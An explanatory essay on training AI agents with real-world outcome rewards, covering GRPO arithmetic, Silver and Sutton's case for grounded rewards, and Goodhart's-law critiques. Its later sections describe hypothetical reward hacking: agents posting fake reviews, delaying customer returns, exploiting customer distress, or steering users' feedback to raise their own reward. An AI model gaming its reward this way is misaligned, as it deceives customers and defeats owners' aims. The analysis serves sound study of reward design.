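# Training AI agents on real-world outcomes, and whether it produces new knowledge

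## Learning from examples and learning from outcomes

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running code, sending messages and placing orders. Developers have so far trained agents mostly on human material. The model first learns to continue text that people wrote, then to give answers that people approve of. Outcome-based training replaces this approval with a measurement. After the agent acts, something happens (a product sells, other researchers cite a paper, a testing machine pulls a metal sample apart), and a number computed from that event determines whether the action becomes more or less likely in future. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience instead of relying, as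 they do now, on human text, expert examples and human preferences.

### Learning by imitation

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, developers run a vast body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of each token that actually came next. The resulting base model has learned a great deal from this text, but it only continues documents. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" and supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by further training a Llama 3.1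 model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Part of that further training is more imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, people (or, increasingly, other models) write examples of good answers, and the model trains to predict them token by token, just as it did with web text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this stage when they built InstructGPT, the forerunner of OpenAI's ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

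Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both forms of imitation learning, which trains a model to match examples. Neither checks whether the examples are good, so the model learns the errors in them along with the skills they demonstrate. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a model trained to reason at length before answering, the Chinese company DeepSeek argued that human examples also cap a model's performance, because the model never gets to try ways of reasoning that no human wrote down. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning in an experimental version called R1-Zero because of this hypothesis, but it did not measure the cap directly.

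### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning (RL) does without examples of the right action. It needs a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, and a reward, which is a number that comes back after the action. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, define the goal as finding the policy π with the highest expected total reward. In the version most textbooks start from, that total is

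J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the policy switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, switching it on earns more reward in a cold room than in a warm one, so the policy shifts toward heating cold rooms without ever being shown a correct setting.

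With a language model, the model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the whole answer is the action. In the simplest setup, a single reward arrives at the end, so the sum above has only one term. Also unlike the thermostat, the model has already been pretrained, and sometimes fine-tuned, before this training begins, so even its first attempts are far from random.

The difference between the two kinds of learning shows when conditions change. Lambert describes an experiment in which Chu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to navigate city streets by compass directions, then tested it with left and right instead. Before the training, the model chose the correct step in the left-and-right test 80.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning on the compass version raised that to 91.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the compass version cut it to 1.3%, apparently because the model had memorised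 which compass word went with which instruction. This is only one task, and a harsh test of memorisation, but it helps explain why researchers look beyond examples.

### One update in numbers

A widely used RL method for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It scores several answers to the same question against one another. Take a question that Lambert uses: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The correct answer is 77. Suppose the model answers four times, and a program awards 1 for "77" and 0 for anything else. Each answer then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it did than its group:

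advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The rewards here are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, and each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Probability of this answer after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 | rises |
| 58 (leaves out 19) | 0 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 | falls |
| 78 (counts 1 as a prime) | 0 | (0 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = −1 | falls |
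| 77 | 1 | (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 | rises |

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in it, then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the first and fourth answers more probable and those of the second and third less probable. Where all four answers open with the same words, these adjustments roughly cancel, and most of the net change falls where right and wrong answers differ. A cap limits how much one batch of answers can change any token's probability. If the cap is 20% and a token starts at a probability of 0.50, GRPO stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.60 in a right answer, and stops lowering it once it reaches 0.40 in a wrong answer.

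Then the model answers new questions with its new weights, and the cycle repeats. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million answers. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model trained on correct answers collected once, at the start, with one trained on correct answers from its own latest version. They performed about equally well early on, but the model trained on fresh answers finished well ahead.

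If only one answer in four is right, its advantage is +1.73 and the three failures get −0.58 each, so a rare success affects the update more than a common one. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An answer the model gives 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, but one it gives once in a million times will, for practical purposes, never be rewarded.

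GRPO's standard form also includes a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training, so that the pursuit of reward does not wreck the abilities it started with. A coefficient, β, sets its strength. Lambert derives the policy that would be ideal under such a penalty:

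ideal probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

So the ideal policy is a reweighted version of the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 1% of the time, the reward for it is 1, and β is 0.2. That answer's weight grows by a factor of e⁵, about 148, and its probability rises from 1% to about 60%. An answer the reference model never gives would stay at zero probability whatever its reward.

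In practice, the constraint is often loose or absent. DeepSeek set β at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but at 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the constraint moved with the model. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both drop the penalty, the former to leave more room for exploration.

### Where the reward comes from

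The arithmetic is the same whatever produced the 1s and 0s. What a model learns from them depends a great deal on their source.

The reward can come from people's opinions. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, whose work included ranking a language model's answers from best to worst. No group of people could rate every attempt in a training run, so the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how much the contractors would like the answer. They then trained the language model to raise that predicted score. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, the model trained this way, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

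A program can do the checking instead, which gives a verifiable reward. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek checked the model's final answers to math problems against known solutions and ran its code against test cases. The model's average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models in this training because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which a model gains reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Verifiable rewards are limited to tasks for which somebody can write a check.

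An agent can also be rewarded for what happens in the world after it acts. If it writes a product listing, the reward can be the week's sales, and if it writes a headline, the reward can be clicks. A research agent can propose a study and be scored on its citations. A materials agent can propose an alloy, which a laboratory casts and tests for tensile strength. Silver and Sutton call rewards like these, which arise from the agent's own environment, "grounded rewards". They are all outcome rewards, meaning that they are computed from what happened after the agent acted, without anyone judging the action itself. A unit test is a small-scale example, since the code runs and either works or fails. But a test takes seconds and gives the same result every time, whereas sales also depend on the weather and a competitor's prices, and citations take years. GRPO's groups also become awkward, because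 comparing four listings for one product requires the shop to split its customers among them.

The remaining option is to predict the response. Developers can train a reward model on past outcomes instead of ratings, for instance on thousands of papers and their citation counts, and let it score a new proposal at once. Lambert explains that the simplest version needs only single cases labelled as successes or failures, not paired comparisons. But the agent then trains against a forecast based on other people's behaviour or on an earlier version of the agent. As the policy changes, its actions look less like the cases the reward model learned from. *DeepSeekMath* addressed this by retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers during training, with a tenth of the older data mixed in. For the finished R1, DeepSeek used reward models on general questions, where no program could check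 the answer, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

### Rewarding the result or the steps

Papers on mathematical reasoning use "outcome reward" slightly more narrowly, to mean a score on the final answer alone. A process reward instead scores the steps along the way. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that, for an agent, a step can be a tool call or a turn in a conversation.

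Suppose a sales agent sends thirty emails and closes a deal. An outcome reward credits all thirty, including a rude one that nearly lost the customer. This error should average out over enough deals, but that can take a lot of them. A process reward, which scores each step, would mark the rude email down straight away. In GRPO's process version, each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps still to come, so credit varies within an answer.

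Process rewards require someone or something to judge each step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), outcome rewards are sparse but hard to cheat when the check is sound, while process rewards carry more information but come from learned models that can be biased or exploited. Labeling the steps is also a problem outside mathematics. *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025) notes that steps are very hard to label where no reference answer exists, and that raising the step scores need not improve the result. Process rewards also build in existing ideas of what a good step looks like, which helps when the aim is careful work but can hinder the search for an approach nobody has thought of. DeepSeek constrained only the format of R1-Zero's reasoning for much the same reason.

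### Training a model and instructing it

Everything described so far changes the model's weights. A user can also tell a finished model to maximise profit, which leaves the weights unchanged. The agent's behaviour then depends on its earlier training, the instruction and what it encounters along the way. Ouyang and colleagues made a comparison that illustrates the difference between training and prompting. Their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 was also given a prompt with examples designed to make it follow instructions, so prompting closed some of the gap and training accounted for the rest.

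The distinction limits what an experiment can prove. If an agent lies to customers after being told to make sales, that shows how an already trained model behaves when given a goal, but not that rewarding sales teaches a model to lie. To show that, researchers have to compare the same model before and after training that rewards sales. Some systems fall in between. They generate many candidates, measure each one and keep the best, without changing the model's weights.

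Both kinds of evidence bear on whether anyone can specify a reward based on real-world outcomes without distortion, and whether training on it yields anything new. Sales are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for serving customers well, and citations are a proxy for useful knowledge. A policy trained on a proxy may learn to raise it without serving customers better or producing more useful knowledge. As for novelty, a GRPO update can only strengthen answers that the model already gives some of the time. But the model generates new samples after every update, so thousands of small changes might lead it to answers that the base model would practically never have produced.

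## The case for rewards measured in the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton think that users can steer an agent that learns from measured outcomes, and that an agent needs such outcomes to go beyond what people already know. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. Their essay appeared in April 2025 as a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book. It is closer to a manifesto than a research paper, with no new experiments and evidence drawn from systems that already existed.

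### Why human data runs short

Only some text is good enough to improve an already strong model, and Silver and Sutton believe that developers have used most of it or soon will. They add that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurement of the slowdown. In their view, more text would not solve the whole problem, because existing writing does not contain theorems nobody has proved or drugs nobody has made.

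Silver and Sutton argue that a strong learner soon outgrows any fixed procedure for making training data, including having models write new text. Arithmetic problems that challenge a weak model, for example, are useless to a strong one. By contrast, an agent that learns from its own attempts meets harder problems as it improves, because it gets further into a task. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

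A shortage of text gives developers a reason to look for other training data, but it doesn't show that the new data must come with a reward from the outside world. Silver and Sutton's argument for such rewards concerns the people who score an agent's work.

### Judging the recipe and tasting the cake

In RLHF, raters usually score what the agent proposes before anyone carries it out. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and contrast it with asking people about the consequences. An expert who scores a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it was tasty.

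The GRPO arithmetic from the previous section shows what is at stake. Suppose an agent proposes two recipes, and both an expert reader and a group of eaters score them out of 10 (the scores are invented):

| Recipe | Expert's score on reading | Advantage | Eaters' score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sponge | 8 | +1 | 7 | −1 |
| Chocolate cake with beetroot | 4 | −1 | 9 | +1 |

Suppose an expert gives a low score to a recipe for beetroot cake that people would enjoy eating. Training an agent on the expert's scores makes it suggest the recipe less often with each update, and because nobody bakes the cake, nobody finds out that the expert was wrong. Training on scores from people who eat the cake makes the agent suggest it more often. Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement like the expert's usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover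 a strategy that its raters underrate.

The distinction depends on whether feedback comes before or after the consequences, so people can still supply grounded rewards. A user does so by reporting how tired they feel after a workout, or how bad a headache is after taking a medicine. Silver and Sutton compare this to a dog, which learns entirely from experience, although much of that experience is of humans. By the same logic, a rating can be grounded for one task and not for another. A reader who rates a joke has already laughed or not laughed, while a reader who rates medical advice hasn't yet experienced its consequences.

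How much human judgement limits a model depends partly on the task. People can often recognise good work they could not produce themselves, so training on their judgements can take a model past its raters' own skill. But this training is still limited by what raters can recognise in advance. That limit matters most when an idea's merit shows only after somebody tries it, as with a new alloy, which is the sort of case Silver and Sutton care about.

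"Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists many signals that could replace human judgment as a reward, including profit, sales, costs, error rates, exam results, crop yields, likes and energy consumption. An agent that tries to reduce global warming could take its reward from measured carbon dioxide levels. The agent would then be rewarded for a method that lowered those levels, even if experts had doubted it.

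Human limits affect some items on the list more than others. People write exams, and nobody can score above full marks. A "like" records what somebody appreciates at first sight, which is close to prejudgement. In Silver and Sutton's example of searching for a stronger material, the measurements come from a materials simulator. A simulator contains only the physics that its programmers knew how to put in, so an alloy whose strength depends on an effect they left out would get a poor score, whereas pulling on a real sample would measure the strength that effect gives it. Sutton has since made much the same point in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, where he and the researcher Khurram Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, and call synthetic data "a big mistake".

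Silver and Sutton also apply the argument to how an agent reasons. They suggest that a model trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by the spirits in things. A model trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might refer to God, and one from 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. Without that contact with the world, Silver and Sutton write, an agent will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge". One remedy they propose is a world model, which predicts what will follow from an action, including the reward. A health assistant with a world model could predict how a user's sleep would change after a recommendation to join a gym, then correct the model based on what happened.

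Training on real-world outcomes needs episodes longer than a single question and answer. Silver and Sutton want agents to live in "streams" of experience that run for months or years, so that an agent can give up some reward now to get more later. They complain that RLHF let developers neglect the tools for this, such as value functions, which estimate how much reward is still to come from a given situation. Developers didn't need those estimates when a rater scored each answer immediately.

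Before language models came to dominate AI, systems trained with reinforcement learning had already beaten people at board games and video games. Those systems worked in simulators with one clear reward, and the approach never extended to open-ended problems. Language models can handle a wider range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton say that in moving to them, the field gave up the ability of systems such as the game-playing AlphaZero to find their own strategies. They think agents that can use computers and run experiments now make it possible to combine that ability with the range of language models.

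### Whether one reward could be enough

The essay builds on a bolder idea from *Reward is enough* (2021), in which Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. Their example is a squirrel whose only reward is food. To eat well through the winter, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, crack them, plan where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels about where they are. It needs no separate reward for memory or planning, because it would go hungry without them.

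How much an agent learns from a single reward depends mostly on the richness of its environment. The thermostat in the previous section also maximised a single reward, but it learned only when to switch on a heater, since nothing else affected the temperature. An agent maximising a shop's profit would have to learn much more, including how to forecast demand, read contracts, bargain with suppliers, write to customers, and either obey the law or avoid getting caught breaking it. In the 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton cautiously write that "there is an argument" that one grounded signal may be sufficient for broadly capable intelligence if an agent optimises it very effectively.

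"Very effectively" is a demanding condition. The hypothesis describes what a good enough learner would end up with, but doesn't specify how much experience it would need. A shop agent that starts with random actions might go bankrupt many thousands of times before it sold anything.

Other critics object to using a single number as the reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) replied that some aspects of natural and artificial intelligence need several rewards that stay separate, and that an agent with only one poses unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour. If the shop's reward is profit minus a penalty for each injured customer, a large enough profit makes up for any number of injuries. If profit and injuries are scored separately, the owner can set a limit on injuries that applies however large the profit is.

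Two of the hypothesis's proponents, Singh and Precup, contributed to a mathematical objection to it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that standard rewards, which depend only on the present situation and action, cannot express some tasks. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and must keep to the same side in both, left or right. If always-left and always-right both earn the maximum reward, then left and right are both best choices in each room. A robot that goes left in the first room and right in the second therefore also earns the maximum, even though it fails the task. The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on what the robot did earlier, so the result limits how people can write rewards more than it limits what rewards can achieve.

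Silver and Sutton concede that an agent pursuing one fixed signal doesn't seem like one people could direct to do whatever they want.

### How a user would steer the agent

Silver and Sutton propose letting the reward change with the user's goal. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the agent's reward. If the user asks for help learning Spanish, the network returns the user's exam results. If the user writes "improve my fitness", it returns some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps. The user also reports from time to time how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton call this a "bi-level optimisation", meaning one optimisation inside another.

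They explain it in words, but it is easy to write out. Let g be the user's goal, xₜ what the network takes in at time t, and φ the network's internal weights, so that r_φ(xₜ, g) is the reward at that moment. At the lower level, the agent looks for the best policy under the present reward:

π_φ = the policy that maximises E[r_φ(x₀, g) + γr_φ(x₁, g) + γ²r_φ(x₂, g) + …]

At the upper level, the developer's training process looks for the reward whose resulting policy pleases the user most:

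φ* = the weights that maximise E[user's feedback after living with π_φ]

The agent optimises the lower line all day, using readings from a watch. The upper line moves slowly because it needs an answer from the user.

Here is the fitness case with invented numbers. The network begins by giving 1 point for every extra thousand steps a day, 1 point for every extra hour of sleep, and 0.2 points for every beat per minute by which the resting heart rate falls. The agent is choosing between two plans:

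| Plan | Steps | Sleep | Resting heart rate | Reward at first | Reward after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long walks late at night | +5,000 | −1 hour | −1 | 5 − 1 + 0.2 = 4.2 | 2 − 3 + 0.2 = −0.8 |
| Short runs in the morning | +2,000 | +0.5 hours | −3 | 2 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 3.1 | 0.8 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.9 |

The agent recommends the night walks. After two weeks the user reports being exhausted, so the upper level cuts the weight on steps to 0.4 and raises the weight on sleep to 3. The morning runs now score higher than the night walks, as does every other plan that protects sleep, including plans the user has never heard of. This is why Silver and Sutton expect a little human feedback to guide a great deal of learning.

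The example leaves out some difficulties. "I'm exhausted" doesn't identify which of the network's weights is faulty, and the network could just as easily have responded by discouraging exercise. The user can report only what they notice, so a plan that felt wonderful but slowly damaged their knees would earn good feedback until their knees hurt.

Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that one may treat the human feedback as the agent's overall objective and the heart rate and sleep readings as means to it. The whole system would then maximise the user's reported satisfaction, which is itself a proxy. The network also takes the conversation as input, so the agent can affect its own reward by what it gets the user to say. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that a capable agent would exploit weaknesses like these.

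### The safety case

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some safety risks. An agent that works alone towards a distant goal gives people fewer chances to step in, so they have to trust it more. Agents that stop thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. The essay also mentions misuse and the loss of jobs.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also describes some benefits of agents that keep learning. Such an agent can adapt when its surroundings change, for example after a hardware failure, a pandemic or a burst of new technology, whereas a fixed system may carry on with behaviour that no longer fits. The paper suggests that the agent could also notice when it is causing people concern or distress and change what it does. It could certainly learn to detect distress, but whether it then acts to relieve that distress depends on the reward. A sales agent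 could use the same skill to tell when a worried customer is about to give in.

Much therefore depends on Silver and Sutton's claim that people can correct a bad reward by trial and error. In the old thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, they suggest, signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward long before the Earth's resources ran out. Managers already do something similar when they see staff gaming a sales target and change the target. The comparison works best when the manager can see the gaming and the staff can't stop the change. Silver and Sutton add that, as with human goals, "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment".

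Finally, they point out that physical experience takes time. Even if AI designs a drug, the trials can't finish overnight, and this may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself. The limit is real for drugs but much weaker for software, where an experiment may take seconds. Slow feedback also delays the correction of bad rewards. If a treatment's harm takes five years to appear, the agent can spend those years learning from a reward that leaves out the harm.

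### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Both men have since started companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, writes that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest seed round. Sovereign AI, a British government programme, has also invested. The company says it aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In September it named six cofounders. Four had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

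Silver calls the planned system a "superlearner". It is meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining, according to Huang and Lin in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the company's investor Sequoia Capital. This goes well beyond the 2025 essay, which proposed combining self-discovery with the breadth that human data had given language models, and whose main example began with human proofs. It also makes early learning much harder, because a superlearner would have to reach its first successes without the abilities that pretraining provides.

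News about Ineffable in 2026 has mostly been about money, staff and computing power. In June, Adshead (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* that the company would build its superlearners on Google's cloud, using a new generation of Nvidia chips.

Sutton's company, by contrast, aims to use very little power. He and Javed left Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI firm, in July 2026 to found Oak Lab. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) describes its long-term goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about enough for a few light bulbs. The founders reason that the world is too large for a model to learn everything about it in advance, so the model has to keep learning while it works. Sequoia has also backed this company, leading a funding round with two other firms.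 Javed announced the round in November without giving the amount, according to *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital* (2026).

The lab takes its name from an older design, which Sutton set out in the abstract of his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*. OaK stands for "options and knowledge", where an option is a learned skill that takes many steps. The agent first constructs a feature, which is some aspect of its situation that it can recognise. It then sets itself the task of bringing that feature about, learns an option that does so, learns to predict what the option leads to, and uses these predictions to plan. For a household robot, the feature might be an open door. Once the robot has learned to open doors, it can plan a trip across the house without planning each movement of its arm.

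The agent therefore sets many of its own goals, and some of its reward can come from within. In *对话强化学习之父萨顿*, an interview in Chinese (Jin, 2026), Sutton says that babies play with a toy until they have learned all they can from it, then pick up another. He wants agents to measure their own learning progress and treat it as an internal reward. That could keep an agent learning through long stretches without sales or exam results to learn from. But this reward differs from the grounded signals in the essay because it tracks what the agent is learning rather than whether anyone is better off.

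Oak Lab has published one early result. The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes a research post on a weakness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. After an error, the method adjusts all the weights, including those that respond only to noise, so the network gradually learns the noise. Sutton and Javed's alternative, NetworkIDBD, learns which inputs help to predict something and assigns credit to those. In their tests, it found the real pattern where the standard method failed. This matters for agents that learn from raw experience, much of which is noise. The tests covered prediction, though, and didn't examine whether outcome rewards take an agent beyond human knowledge.

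According to Hu (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*, Sutton told a conference in July that the full OaK design is coherent in theory but that nobody can implement it yet. He also said that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years.

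## The case that measured outcomes mislead a strong optimiser

Critics of Silver and Sutton often agree that learning from experience will make agents far more capable, but they expect a strong agent to raise a proxy such as sales without giving people what they want.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, when he remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The idea became known as Goodhart's law, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) showed that how badly the measure fails depends on the kind of error it contains.

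### Picking the best of a thousand

An online shop is choosing among 1,000 product listings. Each has a true value V, which is how much good it would do customers, and a measured score M, which is its sales in a trial week. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model treats the score as the value plus an error:

M = V + error

The error covers everything that affects sales without helping customers, such as a holiday or a flattering photo. Suppose the value and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shop keeps the listing with the highest score.

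The variances of independent quantities add up, so M has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24. The winning score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Value and error have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

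average V among listings with score m = m ÷ 2

The winner's value is therefore about 2.3, half its score. The share of the winning score that is value equals the variance of V divided by the variance of M, so it shrinks as the error grows. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the share is only a tenth.

The shop still did well. A listing picked at random has an average value of 0, and even a shop that could see V directly would get only 3.24. The value also keeps rising as the shop searches more listings. The best-scoring listing out of a million scores about 6.9 on average and has a value of about 3.4. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adopts Skalse and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking, which requires that optimising the proxy make expected performance on the true objective worse. The shop's search would not meet that definition, because the measure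 overstates the value of the chosen listing but choosing by it doesn't make the expected value worse.

### Errors with heavy tails

When errors follow a normal distribution, extreme ones are so rare that a very high score is good evidence of value. Many real quantities have heavier tails, so extreme cases are much more common. For example, a listing might sell a hundred times as much as usual because a celebrity mentioned it.

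If the values stay as they were but the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x², one listing in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Among 1,000 listings, the largest error is typically between 30 and 40, while the largest value is still about 3. The winner is almost always the listing with the largest error, and its value averages about 0.08. Searching more listings mostly finds larger errors, and the winner's average value falls to about 0.003 among a million listings.

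The highest scorers can even be worse than those just below them. With this distribution, errors that pass a threshold average twice the threshold. Among listings that score above 20, one with a value of 0 needs an error of at least 20, so its score averages 40. One with a value of 3 needs an error of only 17, so its score averages 3 + 34 = 37. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang combined a value with an upper limit and errors of this general kind, the expected value first rose as selection became stricter, then fell back to what a random choice would give. They suggest that in such cases even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal doesn't justify selecting more narrowly than the top 14%.

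If value has a heavier tail than the measurement error, however, the highest scores come mostly from value, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as benign. Drug research may be such a case, if a few compounds are worth more than thousands of others and laboratory errors stay modest. That would support Silver and Sutton's enthusiasm for scientific measurements, but not for sales or likes, where fashion can produce very large errors.

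These results assume that error and value are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also constructed a case in which the error averages zero at every level of value, but worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so stricter selection makes the expected value fall without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes another kind of dependence, in which lighter-tailed errors make the value fall faster. So a developer can't show that a reward is safe just by checking that its errors are usually small.

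### When the agent causes the error

The shop chose from a fixed set of listings, but training also changes how often an agent produces each kind of answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. A sound answer has an acceptability of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62. A mediocre one has an acceptability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48. The third has an acceptability of 0.4, but its reward is 0.64 because it has a feature that the reward overrates. At first the model gives the first two answers 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time.

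The first section's formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty gives the effect of training on this reward. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so strengthens the optimisation.

| Training | Sound answer | Mediocre answer | Overrated answer | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
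| β = 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Moderate training helps, because the reward ranks the two common answers correctly. Further training makes the model worse while its reward keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would think the model was steadily improving.

An agent that acts in the world can also create new errors. It can post fake reviews, or persuade customers to put off returning a product until the trial week is over. Imagine that an hour spent improving a product adds 1 to both its value and its score, while an hour spent on fake reviews adds 3 to the score and nothing to the value. Score and value are perfectly correlated among honest sellers, but an agent that maximises the score will spend every hour on fake reviews. This error comes from the agent's choices rather than from a probability distribution, so thin tails in past data offer no protection.

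El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a milder version with a recommender system whose suggestions gradually shift its user's tastes. The measure underestimated the strength of this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal across candidate systems. Among the 100,000 candidates they drew, the best by the true goal scored 56,539 on that goal, while the best by the measure scored 61,099 on the measure but only 986 on the goal. They call the model very simplified and don't offer it as evidence about real platforms. The simulation shows that an algorithm's influence on people can spoil a measure even if the algorithm has no intention to deceive anyone and no ability to plan.

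### Paying for one task out of several

Economists study a similar problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The larger the bonus for a measured task, the more pay the worker gives up by spending time on anything else. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus.

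*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies an earlier example about teachers' pay to AI. A bonus for test scores would encourage a teacher to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A teacher on a fixed salary has no financial reason to neglect either. The school gives up some improvement in test scores but gets better teaching overall.

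Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the model to AI agents. They use a number λ, between 0 and 1, for how far the reward governs the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the owner's real aims:

weight on a measured quality = λ × its weight in the reward + (1 − λ) × its true weight

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ) × its true weight

For example, an agent rewarded for revenue might have 100 units of effort to divide between closing sales, which revenue measures, and checking that the product suits the customer, which it doesn't. The owner cares equally about both tasks, the reward gives sales the same weight as the owner does, and the benefit from each task grows with the square root of the effort spent on it.

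| λ | Effort on closing sales | Effort on checking suitability | Total benefit to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 |

Wang and Huang prove that some loss is unavoidable whenever the evaluation misses a quality that matters and λ is above zero. They present this as proof that reward hacking is structural and that no developer can fix it with a patch. But the theorem doesn't determine how large the loss is. In the middle row it is only 5%, so an agent that keeps most of the good habits it learned from human text might do little harm.

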